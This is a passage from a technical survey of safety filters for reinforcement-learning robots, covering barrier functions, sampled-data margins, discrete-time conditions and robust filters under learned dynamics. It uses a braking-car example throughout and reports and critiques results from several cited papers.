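The number of grid points also grows quickly with the number of action components. With 22 values for each of 12 components, the grid would have about 10¹⁶ points. The lemma's bound is smaller because it includes only the grid cells across the safe action set, but an algorithm that doesn't know where this set lies has to search the whole range.

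### What the search costs

Zhao and colleagues timed the algorithm on two simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding one hazard. One was a simple robot with two action components, moving and turning. The other was a four-legged robot with 12. Each row averages 200 runs:

| Robot | Directions | Time per search (s) | Runs in which the first phase found a safe action | Safe actions found |
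|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 components | 3 | 0.023 | 96.2% | 1.2 |
| 2 components | 10 (used) | 0.076 | 100% | 4.6 |
| 2 components | 100 | 0.737 | 100% | 25.7 |
| 12 components | 3 | 0.068 | 80.2% | 2.0 |
| 12 components | 20 (used) | 0.461 | 98.1% | 10.7 |
| 12 components | 100 | 2.190 | 100% | 33.9 |

The larger robot needed only twice as many directions, so random search avoided the exponential growth of a grid. Each direction took about three times as long, because each simulated step of the four-legged robot takes longer. The success rates come from one hazard and one task, and a much smaller share of actions could be safe in a more crowded scene. In about four of the 200 runs with 20 directions, the first phase failed and the algorithm fell back on its grid. A 12-dimensional grid has 531,441 actions even with only three values per component.

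These times are long for a physical robot. A car moving at 2 m/s travels 0.92 m in 0.461 seconds. In simulation, the environment can pause during the search, so the search only slows training. Each training iteration in the experiments had 30,000 steps. If one step in ten needed a correction, the searches would add about 4 minutes per iteration for the small robot and 23 minutes for the four-legged one. Searching fewer directions takes less computation, but the filter then changes the policy's actions more than necessary. On a task with four hazards, the average return with three directions was 74% of the return with ten, and using more than ten brought no improvement.

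Simulation took about 98% of the computing time. For every trial action, the program advances MuJoCo by one step, evaluates φ, and restores the previous state. This works in simulation because the program can save and reload the complete state. On a physical robot, the program would first have to copy the measured state of the robot and its surroundings into the simulator, so measurement errors would also affect the safety check.

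The directions are independent, so separate copies of the simulator can search them at the same time. Zhao and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem in which half the range of each action component is safe, so with m components, 1/2^m of all actions are safe. With 12 components, that is one action in 4,096. The parallel version took nearly the same time as they increased the number of directions exponentially. Parallel search doesn't reduce the number of simulations, so the hardware needed grows exponentially instead of the running time.

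### Successors since 2025

Later methods use graphics processors to run hundreds of simulations at once, and several replace the grid with a known safe manoeuvre. The closest successor, *Sim2CBF* (Knoedler, Liu and colleagues, 2026), takes its barrier function V from a simulated backup manoeuvre, as other backup filters do, with V ≤ 0 when the manoeuvre stays safe. It then simulates a handful of actions for one step each, including the proposed action and the backup action, and computes by how much each satisfies or violates the barrier condition. AdamBA uses only whether each trial action is safe. Sim2CBF also uses the size of the violation, so it can interpolate between the trial actions and solve a small quadratic program for the best mixture.

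In the braking car example, interpolation needs only two simulations. At d = 2.5 m and v = 1.5 m/s, the barrier rule for the index with n = 1 and k = 1 requires u ≤ −1. The proposal u = 1 violates this by 2, and full braking satisfies it with 1 to spare. Interpolating to the point where the violation is zero puts weight 2/3 on full braking and 1/3 on the proposal, which gives u = −1. This is exactly the limit because the condition is linear in u. If the condition is nonlinear in u, interpolation can return an unsafe action.

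To compensate, Knoedler and colleagues blend the result with the backup action, using only the backup action at V = 0. On a one-dimensional test problem with 50 sampled disturbances per evaluation, the filter needed 200 parallel simulations, compared with 1,050 for a method that tests 20 actions and picks the nearest safe one. On a real seven-joint arm that had to push a cereal box without toppling it, each decision took 45 milliseconds on average and 66 at most. Knoedler and colleagues prove only that, without disturbances, the predicted backup manoeuvre is safe at the sampled instants within the simulated horizon. In simulation, with the mass of the box known only within a range, 92% of 50 trials were safe.

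The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) simulates the proposed action and then samples sequences of later actions. If at least one sequence stays safe and ends in a set where the robot can remain, such as standing still, the filter accepts the proposal and stores the sequence. If every sample fails, the robot follows the sequence stored earlier. A failed search can therefore cause an unnecessary intervention but not a safety violation, provided that the model is exact and the filter accepted the first proposal. The paper also bounds how often such interventions are unnecessary. For example, if each sample had a 1% chance of being safe, the probability that 688 independent samples all miss would be below 0.1%.

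A single backup policy can make a filter needlessly cautious. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several in parallel, keeps those whose predicted paths are safe, selects the one that leaves the most freedom of action, and then solves one quadratic program. It ran on a wheeled robot among pedestrians and on a quadrotor with virtual moving obstacles.

Parallel simulation can also account for physical properties that the robot doesn't know, such as friction or mass. According to *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025), 100 simulators that each run ten times faster than real time can replay a planned movement under 1,000 different assumptions in the time the movement takes. Checking only one in a thousand steps of each replay raises the number of assumptions to a million.

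Other researchers avoid simulation at run time by learning a barrier function that takes both the state and the action as inputs. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) develops such a function, which lets a filter assess a candidate action without predicting the next state. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) extends the approach to high-dimensional systems with bounded uncertainty and learns from interaction with a black-box simulator. In *FAITH* (2026), a learned filter outperformed a numerical search over actions. These methods move simulation from run time to training, but a network can misjudge an unsafe action that simulating one step would have caught.

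## Safety in discrete time and between samples

A digital controller measures the state at regular intervals, computes an action and holds it constant until the next measurement (a zero-order hold). A reinforcement-learning policy works the same way, with one action per time step. But the invariance proofs for barrier functions and safety indices assume that the controller can react at every instant.

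A single step can take the braking car out of its protected region. With n = 1, k = 1 and σ = 0, the index is φ = 0.5 − d + v. At d = 2.1 m and v = 1.5 m/s, φ is −0.1, so the safe set algorithm lets the policy accelerate at 2 m/s². After one step of 0.1 seconds, d is 1.94 m, v is 1.7 m/s and φ is +0.26. The car can still stop in time because this index includes a large distance margin. An index whose boundary is the exact stopping distance has no margin. At d = 1.5 m and v = 1.9 m/s, the car has almost 0.1 m to spare, but accelerating at 1 m/s² for one step leaves it 0.2 m short of the distance it needs.

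The barrier rule φ' ≤ −λφ has the same weakness when λ is large. At d = 2.1 and v = 1.5, the rule with λ = 20 per second permits u = 0.5, and φ is +0.10 one step later. With λ = 1, it requires u ≤ −1.4 and φ stays negative. One step multiplies φ by roughly 1 − λΔt, where Δt is the time step, so a negative φ can become positive when λΔt exceeds 1.

Shorter steps do not always remove the problem. In a toy experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a robot sets its speed and turning rate every 0.01 seconds and tries to drive straight ahead at constant speed. The safety index is positive whenever the line along the robot's heading passes too close to an obstacle. A filter tests candidate actions in a simulator and picks one that lowers the index. One version simulated each action for 0.01 seconds, as long as the robot would hold it, and the index fell steadily below zero. The other version simulated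 each action for 0.00001 seconds, which approximates the continuous-time rule, and its index jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60. An action that lowers the index over 0.00001 seconds can raise it over 0.01 seconds, because the terms that the continuous-time rule neglects grow with the square of the step. This is one simulated setup, but simulating each action for as long as the robot will hold it is an easy remedy.

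### The discrete-time condition

Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried the barrier condition over to systems that move in steps, and applied it to a two-legged robot walking among moving obstacles. In its common form, the condition compares the value of h at one step with its value at the next:

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_t), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

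Here γ is the largest fraction of h that the system may use up in one step. It has no units, unlike the rate in the continuous condition. The proof of safety takes one line. Applying the inequality t times gives

h(x_t) ≥ (1 − γ)^t h(x_0),

and the right side is nonnegative if h(x_0) is. With γ = 1 the condition only asks that h be nonnegative at the next step, which is the rule that the implicit safe set algorithm applies inside its region.

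For the car, the next value of the index has an exact formula:

φ_{t+1} = φ_t + Δt(v + u) + ½Δt²u.

At d = 2.1 and v = 1.5, φ after the step is 0.05 + 0.105u, so with γ = 1 the car must brake at 0.48 m/s² or harder. With γ = 0.1, φ may rise from −0.1 to at most −0.09, which requires u ≤ −1.33. This is slightly looser than the bound of −1.4 from the continuous rule with λ = 1, which does not include the effect of braking on the car's speed during the step.

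The same effect helps at the car's hardest state, full speed with φ = 0, where the continuous rule allows only u = −2. With a step of 0.1 seconds, every action from −2 to −1.90 brings φ to zero or below at the next sample, so a search only has to find one action in that interval instead of a single exact value.

### A harder search for the safe action

For control-affine dynamics, the continuous-time condition is linear in the action, but the discrete-time condition usually is not, because it contains h at the next state and h is usually nonlinear.

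Suppose a robot moving in a plane chooses a velocity of up to 3 m/s and holds it for one second. An obstacle of radius 1 m sits at the origin, the robot is at (−1.5, 0), and h is the squared distance to the origin minus 1. Standing still satisfies the condition, and so does the velocity (3, 0), which takes the robot to (1.5, 0), the same distance from the obstacle on the other side. The average of these two velocities, (1.5, 0), violates the condition because it takes the robot to the obstacle's centre. The set of allowed actions is therefore not convex, so it cannot be the feasible set of a quadratic program.

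For discrete-time control barrier functions, Agrawal and Sreenath obtain a nonlinear program, which under certain conditions reduces to one with a quadratic objective and quadratic constraints. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) identifies non-convexity as an added difficulty for reinforcement learning, whose theory uses discrete time. The search for a safe action can be non-convex even with linear dynamics, and in general a solver cannot finish such a search in real time. The difficulty depends on the shape of h. If a robot had to stay inside a disc rather than outside one, h would be concave and the permitted velocities would form a disc, which is convex. Usevitch, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2025), in *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, use convex optimization for conditions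 in which h is a matrix instead of a number. The boundary search of the implicit safe set algorithm does not need convexity, since it only checks whether each trial action is safe.

### What happens between two samples

The velocity (3, 0) satisfies the discrete condition but drives the robot straight through the obstacle. The proof covers only the states at the samples. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) gives this as the reason for choosing a different condition for a crane that has to avoid moving obstacles.

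How much this matters depends on the system and the time step. The braking car can dip below its distance limit between two safe samples only if it reverses direction during the step. The dip is at most |u|Δt²/8, which under full braking is 2.5 mm for a step of 0.1 seconds and 25 cm for a step of one second.

### Margins from a bound on the second derivative

A designer can cover the gap by tightening the condition at the sample by a margin. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive one from a bound on how quickly ḣ can change. Let M be a number such that ḧ ≥ −M throughout the step, whatever the action. Write h₀ and ḣ₀ for the values at the sample. After a time τ,

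h(τ) ≥ h₀ + τḣ₀ − ½Mτ².

Now require the action to satisfy

ḣ₀ ≥ −(γ/Δt)h₀ + ½MΔt.

Substituting this into the first inequality gives

h(τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/Δt)h₀ + ½Mτ(Δt − τ).

For τ between 0 and Δt, both terms on the right are nonnegative, so the system is safe throughout the step. For control-affine dynamics, the requirement is linear in the action, so the quadratic program can still enforce it.

For the car with h = −φ, ḣ = −v − u and ḧ = −u, so M = 2 and the margin ½MΔt is 0.1. At d = 2.1 and v = 1.5, with γ = 1, the car must brake at 0.6 m/s² or more, compared with 0.48 m/s² for safety only at the sample times.

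Earlier margins multiply a bound on how far the state can drift in one step by a bound on how strongly the condition depends on the state. Breeden and colleagues compare one such margin with three of their own. They also measure the *physical margin*, the width of the strip just inside the boundary of the safe set that a condition may keep the system from entering. The table applies the four margins to the car at d = 2.1 and v = 1.5, with α(h) = h in every row. The last two columns give the physical margins that Breeden and colleagues computed for a unicycle steering around an obstacle of radius 10.

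| What the margin bounds | Margin for the car | Largest permitted u (m/s²) | Unicycle, 0.1 s steps | Unicycle, 0.01 s steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of the state, exponential estimate (earlier work) | 0.72 | −2.12 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 |
| Drift of the state, linear estimate | 0.68 | −2.08 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| Worst change of the condition over reachable states | 0.59 | −1.99 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| Second derivative of h | 0.10 | −1.50 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

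The first two margins require more braking than the car has, in a state from which it could easily stop. Making the time step ten times shorter makes the last margin's strip a hundred times thinner, while the other strips become roughly ten times thinner once the steps are short. In a simulation with 0.1-second steps, a unicycle passed through a corridor 0.3 units wide with the second-derivative margin but stopped in front of it with the others.

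A margin can also leave the safe action set empty. Breeden and colleagues prove that a permitted action always exists if, at every state in the set, some action meets the continuous condition with an amount m to spare, and the step is short enough, in particular no longer than 2m/M. For the car with k = 1, full braking at top speed only just stops φ from rising, so m is zero and no step length qualifies. With k = 1.1, full braking at 2 m/s lowers φ at 0.2 m/s, so m = 0.2 and steps of up to 0.2 seconds qualify.

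These margins apply to barrier functions of relative degree one. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) adds the term ½MΔt to the last stage of a high-order barrier function, where the action appears. The method also handles tasks in which the system must reach a target by a deadline and stay there. In unicycle simulations, it remained safe in cases where ordinary high-order barrier functions failed. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) bounds the same error, which is the change in the condition's value between the sample and later in the step, for groups of agents, some of which may be hostile.

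### Zero-order barrier functions

A second family of methods keeps the discrete condition and adds a buffer δ to it. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, require

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ h(x_t) − γh(x_t) + δ, with δ ≥ G·V·Δt,

where G bounds the length of the gradient of h and V bounds the speed at which the state moves. (Their version allows a general function in place of γh.) Within one step, h cannot change by more than G·V·Δt. If it is at least δ at the end of the step, it was therefore nonnegative throughout.

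The buffer can be much larger than necessary. For the car with the plain distance h = d − 0.5, G is 1 and V is 2.83, because the state includes the speed as well as the position. That gives δ = 0.28 m, while the actual dip is at most 2.5 mm. Tan and colleagues used δ = 0.01 in a simulation of a similar vehicle that started at a speed of 2 with steps of 0.1 seconds. Their bound requires at least 0.2 in that case, so the vehicle stayed safe but the theorem did not guarantee it.

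The attraction of the method is that it needs no derivatives of h. With the plain distance, whose relative degree is two, the action is missing from the continuous condition but appears in the exact prediction for the next sample:

d_{t+1} = d − 0.1v − 0.005u.

This works only if the prediction is accurate enough. Forward Euler, the simplest numerical method, assumes the car keeps its current speed for the whole step, so it predicts d − 0.1v, which does not depend on the action u. Tan and colleagues show that with Runge–Kutta methods, a standard family of integration formulas, the action appears in the prediction only if the method's order is at least the relative degree.

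Even when the action appears in the condition, it may be too weak to satisfy it. Over its whole range, u changes the car's next distance by 2 cm. With γ = 1 and no buffer, the condition only checks that the next state is allowed, so the car can still enter doomed states. With γ = 0.1, the condition limits the speed to about d − 0.5, as the safety index does with k = 1. In general, γ has the same role as Δt/k, so the designer still has to choose it to suit the brakes.

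The condition also covers limits that depend on the action. Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle on hilly ground that tips over if it turns too sharply at too high a speed. The filter kept the vehicle within the tipping limit, which the unfiltered controller exceeded. The filter can predict the next state with a linearized model, by numerical integration, or by simulating many sampled actions in parallel. The last method suits reinforcement learning in a physics simulator. The crane controller uses a version for moving obstacles and uncertain dynamics.

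### Sampling faster, braking harder, and delays

Many engineers run the controller fast and accept the small violations that remain. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Dorobantu et al., 2022) studied sampled safety through approximate discrete-time models, and later work adopts its notion of *practical safety*. A practically safe system stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe region, and the enlargement can be as small as the designer likes if the controller samples fast enough.

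Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, prove a version of this claim and then remove the violations by adding to the controller's action a constant multiple, 1/ε, of the direction that raises h fastest. For the car with k = 1, this means extra braking of 1/ε at all times. With ε = 2 (0.5 m/s² of extra braking) and λ = 1 in the barrier rule, their bound on the time step is about 0.08 seconds. The theorem assumes that the action has no limits, but at top speed on the edge of its region the car is already braking fully and cannot brake harder.

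Bahati and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is conservative and that its constants are hard to find in practice. As an alternative, they propose a controller that monitors the barrier condition continuously and computes a new action only when the condition is about to fail. They prove that there is a minimum time between updates, so the controller never has to update infinitely often in a finite period. In their cruise-control simulations, the adjusted controller still broke the limit when it sampled too slowly but stayed within it at higher sampling rates.

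Delay adds a further error, because the action takes effect in a state the controller has not yet measured. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) stores the actions that have been sent but have not yet taken effect, simulates the system forward under them, and applies the barrier condition to the predicted state. Suppose the car at d = 2.1 and v = 1.5 has a delay of 0.1 seconds, and an acceleration of 1 m/s² has already been sent. By the time a new action takes effect, the car will be at 1.945 m and 1.6 m/s. The filter must therefore respond to φ = +0.155, not the measured −0.1.

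To cover the time between samples, Singletary and colleagues require the condition to hold at every state the system could reach in one step. If no action achieves this, the controller switches to its backup policy. They tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, that had to stay within 0.5 m of its starting point. The ordinary condition kept it there at 40 updates per second but failed at 20, and also failed with a 30-millisecond delay. The robust condition kept the vehicle inside. The guarantee requires an accurate model and a known delay. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) addresses delays missing from the model, for linear systems.

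Singletary and colleagues note that checking only the path the chosen action would produce would be less conservative than checking all reachable states, but would make the constraint nonlinear in the action. A filter that uses a simulator to search for actions does not need a linear constraint, so it can record the distance at several moments during each simulated step and reject an action if any recorded distance is too small.

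### An index rule for finite time steps

The worst-case rule for the safety index of a robot in the plane assumed a negligible time step. Zhao and colleagues give a second rule for steps of length Δt. It fixes n = 1 in the collision-avoidance index and sets two requirements. The margin σ must exceed the largest distance by which the robot can approach an obstacle in one step. The constant k must satisfy

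(η₀/Δt + v_max)/k ≤ min(−a_min, a_max),

where η₀ is a positive number that sets how much φ must fall per step while it is positive. The paper prints this rule without the division by k, but its proof uses the division, and without it no positive η₀ would work for the car.

The second requirement comes from the head-on case, where full braking at top speed must cancel the rise in φ caused by the approach and lower φ by a further η₀ within the step. The limit a_max appears because a robot that starts too close to an obstacle behind it must be able to accelerate away.

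For the car, the rule becomes k ≥ 1 + η₀/(2Δt). If φ must fall at 0.2 m/s, k must be at least 1.1. The margin σ must exceed 2Δt, the distance the car travels in one step at top speed.

| Time step (s) | Smallest σ (m) | Distance at which a car at 2 m/s reaches φ = 0 (m) | Speed limit at d = 1 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| negligible | 0 | 2.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.72 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.80 | 0.36 |
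| 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.90 | 0.27 |

At 0.1 seconds, the state d = 2.1, v = 1.5 is no longer inside the protected region, since its φ is now +0.25.

The theorem also limits the length of the time step. For the steering car, with accelerations between −2 and 2 m/s² and turning rates between −2 and 2 rad/s, the limit is about 0.14 seconds. The theorem still assumes that only one obstacle matters at a time, but an obstacle now matters if its safety index could become positive within one step. This assumption is harder to meet with long steps or in crowded scenes.

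One part of the proof is loose because it assumes that a distance growing at the start of a time step will be larger at the end, although the held action could reverse the motion in between. This does not affect the braking car because its speed changes steadily, so if it is backing away at both ends of a step, it backs away throughout. The argument needs more care for robots that turn. Zhao and colleagues suggest making the filter slightly stricter in practice by subtracting a small buffer from the right side of the condition on the next φ. Their main benchmark runs do not test this theorem because they set η to zero, which the discrete rule does not permit.

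### The convergence trigger

The required fall in φ varies with the state as η = η₀|cos θ|, where θ is again the angle between heading and obstacle. The factor |cos θ| is there because acceleration has no immediate effect on the distance when the obstacle is exactly to the side. But η is zero at that angle, so the filter accepts a φ that never falls, and a robot inside the forbidden zone may circle an obstacle forever at a constant distance.

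The convergence trigger breaks the circle. It runs after the ordinary filter and acts only when φ is positive and |cos θ| is below a small threshold. What it does depends on the speed:

- Below half the top speed, it samples safe actions until it finds one with an acceleration of at least half the smaller of the two limits. The robot speeds up if the obstacle is slightly behind it and brakes if the obstacle is slightly ahead.
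- At or above half the top speed, it samples until it finds a safe action that changes θ at no less than a set rate.

The turn pushes |cos θ| past the threshold, so η is no longer negligible at the next step. Since this recurs, φ falls by at least a fixed amount every few steps and reaches zero in finite time. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold to half the smallest change in cos θ that such a turn produces or to 0.87, whichever is smaller.

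The published bound on the number of steps needs a correction because it allows v_max/min(−a_min, a_max) steps for reaching half speed, but that expression is a time. For the car, it is one second, or ten steps of 0.1 seconds. The proof also doesn't show how a robot with the obstacle slightly ahead reaches half speed, since the rule makes it brake.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trigger in 20 trials, starting simulated robots from the same unsafe state. With the trigger, the robots returned to the safe set within 100 time steps in every trial. Robots that followed a learned policy without a filter moved in and out of the unsafe area.

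## Barrier conditions when the dynamics are learned or uncertain

The conditions so far rely on a formula or simulator that matches the real system. If the braking car's brakes wear until they deliver only 80% of the commanded deceleration, full braking gives 1.6 m/s² instead of 2, but the filter still uses the old value.

The exact barrier function, d − 0.5 − v²/4, fails immediately. At d = 1.5 m and v = 2 m/s the filter commands full braking, but the car now needs 4/3.2 = 1.25 m to stop. It stops 0.25 m from the wall instead of the required 0.5 m. The filter cannot correct this, because full braking was already the only action it permitted.

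The safety index with n = 1, k = 1 and σ = 0 starts the braking at 2.5 m, and full braking from there would stop the car 1.25 m from the wall. However, the filter commands only the least braking that is sufficient under its model. With the barrier rule φ' ≤ −φ, the car stops 0.46 m from the wall, which avoids a collision but is 4 cm inside the forbidden zone. The invariance proof also fails, because φ' at top speed is now 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 even under full braking.

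Raising k to 1.25 brings φ' under full braking back to zero, so a safe action exists again at every speed. The condition also has to allow for the model error. With the old model and k = 1.25, the filter commands 1.6 m/s² of braking at top speed, but the actual braking is 1.28 m/s² and φ still rises at 0.4 per second.

### The robust condition

Write the true motion as the model plus an error e:

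ẋ = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u + e.

The true rate of change of h is then ∇h·(f̂ + ĝu) + ∇h·e. The filter can compute the first term but not the second. If ε is a number such that ∇h·e ≥ −ε for every error that could occur, the filter can enforce

∇h·(f̂ + ĝu) − ε ≥ −α(h).

The true ḣ is then at least −α(h), so the invariance proof still applies. Only the component of the error along ∇h affects ḣ. If the designer knows only that the error's norm is at most E, setting ε = ‖∇h‖E is safe but usually larger than necessary.

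For the car, the error is at most 0.4 m/s² and affects only the acceleration, so it changes φ' by at most 0.4k. The robust condition is v + ku + 0.4k ≤ −λφ. At top speed on the edge of the region, full braking satisfies it if 2 − 2k + 0.4k ≤ 0, which again gives k ≥ 1.25. The cruder bound based on the length of the gradient requires k to be at least 1.33. A bound that varies with the action allows gentler braking. At 1 m/s on the edge, the constant margin requires a braking command of 1.2 m/s², but 1.0 m/s² is enough if the error is known to be 20% of the command.

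Without a margin, the system can leave the region, though often not by much. If the filter enforces the model's condition with α(h) = γh, the true rate satisfies ḣ ≥ −γh − ε. Where h = −ε/γ, the right side is zero, so h cannot fall further. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result in which the enlargement of the safe set depends only on the error's effect on ḣ, whereas the earlier notion of input-to-state safety measures the error in the whole state. For the car with k = 1, ε is 0.4 and γ is 1, so φ can never exceed 0.4. In the run that ended 4 cm too close, φ peaked at 0.18. The result doesn't help with the exact barrier function, because it requires actions that satisfy the model's condition outside the region, and the car has none there.

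### Gaussian processes

The robust condition requires a value for ε, which a model learned from data doesn't automatically provide. Gaussian process regression supplies an estimate. For each input, it returns a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near recorded data and grows with distance from it. A function called the kernel sets how similar the outputs at two inputs are expected to be.

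In their probabilistic safeguard, Zhao and colleagues use a Gaussian process to predict the next state. The true next state lies within βσ of the prediction with probability at least 1 − δ, where β depends on δ and the data. The filter accepts an action if

φ(μ(x, u)) + Lβσ(x, u) < max(φ(x) − η, 0),

where L is the most that φ can change per unit of change in the state. The second term on the left is the margin. It depends on the action, so an untested action may fail where a familiar one passes. Since the condition is not linear in u, the filter uses the boundary search from the implicit safe set algorithm.

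If σ is large everywhere, no action satisfies the condition. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by recording one transition at each point of a grid over the state space, using an action that raises d', the rate at which the distance changes, by at least a fixed amount. σ is zero at the recorded points, and the grid spacing limits how much it can grow between them. With a fine enough grid and a large enough k, every state has a safe action. The theory requires deterministic dynamics and noise-free measurements.

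For a simulated two-joint arm near a wall, the procedure gave 2,516 transitions and k = 2.54. Throughout 2,000 time steps, the computed upper bound on φ stayed above the true value, and φ met its condition. With k = 0.1, many states had no safe action.

### Per step or per episode

A safety guarantee "with probability 1 − δ" may apply to each step separately or to all steps together. Zhao and colleagues state their safety theorem for one step: if φ ≤ 0 now, then φ ≤ 0 at the next step with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 1%, adding up the per-step risks gives no guarantee beyond 100 steps. If failures at different steps were independent, the chance of 1,000 safe steps in a row would be about 1 in 23,000.

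On the other reading, the bound is uniform, so with probability 1 − δ the true dynamics lie inside the interval at *every* state and action at once. This puts "for all states" inside the probability statement rather than outside it. If the bound holds, every step of every episode is safe. If it fails, the model is wrong somewhere, which the system may or may not reach. Zhao and colleagues state their basic interval in the weaker form but chose β for the arm from a uniform bound. With fixed data, that supports a stronger claim than their theorem makes. They also point out that RL-CBF, in which Cheng and co-authors paired a barrier filter with a learned Gaussian process, has no uniform error bound and hence no formal guarantee.

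*Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes* (Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani, 2020) uses the uniform form throughout, with f unknown and g known. Its method searches for a function B that is zero or negative at the starting states and positive at the unsafe ones. At every state, some action must keep B from rising for every error in a box around the learned model. The probability guarantee therefore covers a whole trajectory of any length.

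They tested this on a jet-engine model with two state variables, using 35 noisy samples and an error bound of ±0.05 in each component. The guaranteed probability of safety was 0.9839, but they estimated it from a million random realizations because the theoretical constant β was too hard to compute. They also fitted the kernel's parameters to the 35 samples, although the theory treats the kernel as known. The method also requires that B never increase anywhere in the state space, which is the strict early form of the barrier condition.

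### Neural networks and ensembles

Gaussian processes scale badly with the number of samples, and a grid over a large state space is impractical. For Safety Gym, Zhao and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural-network approximation, a deep Gaussian process, and note that the guarantee then no longer holds. Even so, on one goal-reaching task, the filtered agent had about 1% of an unfiltered agent's cost rate over training and 94% of its reward. On a pushing task, the figures were 0.06% and 88%. Another safeguard, which learned a neural model without an error bound and assumed that costs are linear in the action, left the cost rates slightly higher than with no safeguard.

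A common way to estimate the uncertainty of neural networks is to train several on the same data from different random starting weights. Where their predictions differ, the model is probably unreliable. CRABS, a method that learns a barrier function together with the dynamics, uses such an ensemble. But disagreement between the networks does not bound their error, because they can all be wrong in the same way.

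Suppose the car's brakes work perfectly up to 1 m/s² and fade above that, and the training data come from gentle driving. Five networks fitted to these data may all extrapolate linearly and predict 2 m/s² at full braking, with almost no disagreement, when the true value is 1.6 m/s². A margin based on their spread would be close to zero where the car needs a margin of 0.4 m/s². Engineers can multiply the spread by a factor until it covers the errors on held-out data, but that calibrates it only for data like the held-out set.

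### Koopman models and a margin from held-out data

A more direct approach is to skip the uncertainty estimate and measure the model's error on held-out data. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a Koopman model. Such a model adds nonlinear functions of the state to the list of state variables, so that the longer list z evolves almost linearly:

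z_{t+1} ≈ Az_t + Bu_t.

If the barrier function is also linear in z, with the form h(z) = c·z + d, the discrete-time barrier condition is linear in the action, so a quadratic program can enforce it.

Let r be the difference between the true next z and the prediction. It changes h by c·r, so c plays the part of ∇h. Kushwaha and Biron compute |c·r| on 2,000 held-out transitions, take the 95th percentile as the margin ρ, and require

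h(Az_t + Bu_t) ≥ (1 − γ)h(z_t) + ρ.

If |c·r| ≤ ρ, the true next h is at least (1 − γ)h(z_t), and the system stays in the region. Split conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns such a percentile into a one-step guarantee, provided the new transition comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones. This guarantee doesn't cover a whole episode. For 98% confidence over 1,000 steps with two barriers, the chance of error per barrier per step must be at most 1 in 100,000. With only 2,000 held-out transitions, the method returns an infinite margin. No action could satisfy the resulting constraint, although Kushwaha and Biron describe it as trivially satisfied. A finite margin would require about 100,000 held-out transitions.

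They added the filter to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and trained each combination with three random seeds. The model came from 10,000 random transitions, with 32 added functions. The violation rates below are shares of time steps at the final evaluation:

| Task | Margin ρ | Violations, SAC alone | Violations with filter | Lowest barrier value with filter |
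|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 0.0009 | 23.0% | 0% | 1.94 |
| CartPole, tracking | 0.0009 | 35.0% | 0% | 1.81 |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 0.0013 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| Walker, speed limit | 0.698 | 77.8% | 37.0% | −7.8 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 1.782 | 97.9% | 82.8% | −18.8 |

The filter did not reduce reward on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, but the reported zero violations should be read with caution. The cart must stay within 0.2 m of the centre, so the smaller of its two barrier values cannot exceed 0.2, yet the lowest reported value is 1.94. The barrier was therefore either scaled or set for a much wider range than the task allows. A wider range would fit the task's own cost measure, which was 9.6 on balancing both with and without the filter. Violations also occurred during training,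 since the lowest barrier value started below zero and rose above it during the first 20,000 steps.

For the quadrotor, a barrier on altitude alone has relative degree two, so Kushwaha and Biron added vertical speed to it, as a safety index does.

On the two walking robots, by contrast, foot impacts change the speed abruptly. A linear model can't follow this, and adding more functions did not shrink ρ. Kushwaha and Biron partly blame the condition itself, concluding that every action passes when h is far below zero because the right side is negative. This seems inconsistent with their numbers. With γ = 0.9, a walker at h = −7.8 would have to reach about −0.08 in a single step, which no action could plausibly do. The slack variable absorbs the shortfall, and they do report frequent slack on both robots. Tightening the condition made things worse. With γ = 0.7, the filter overrode the policy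 in 85% of steps and the walker never learned to walk properly. With γ = 0.5, slack was needed at most steps and the violation rate reached 84.5%. Each of these variants ran with only one seed.

ρ is useful because it is available before any training and separated the tasks where the filter worked from those where it failed. The evidence is coarse, since the tasks form two clusters with nothing in between. The size of ρ is also hard to interpret without comparing it with how much an action can change h in one step. For the braking car with steps of 0.1 seconds, full braking at top speed on the edge of the region brings φ to −0.01 with k = 1 and to −0.06 with k = 1.25. A margin above 0.01 in the first case, or above 0.06 in the second, leaves no permitted action there.

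### Learning the error in the barrier's derivative

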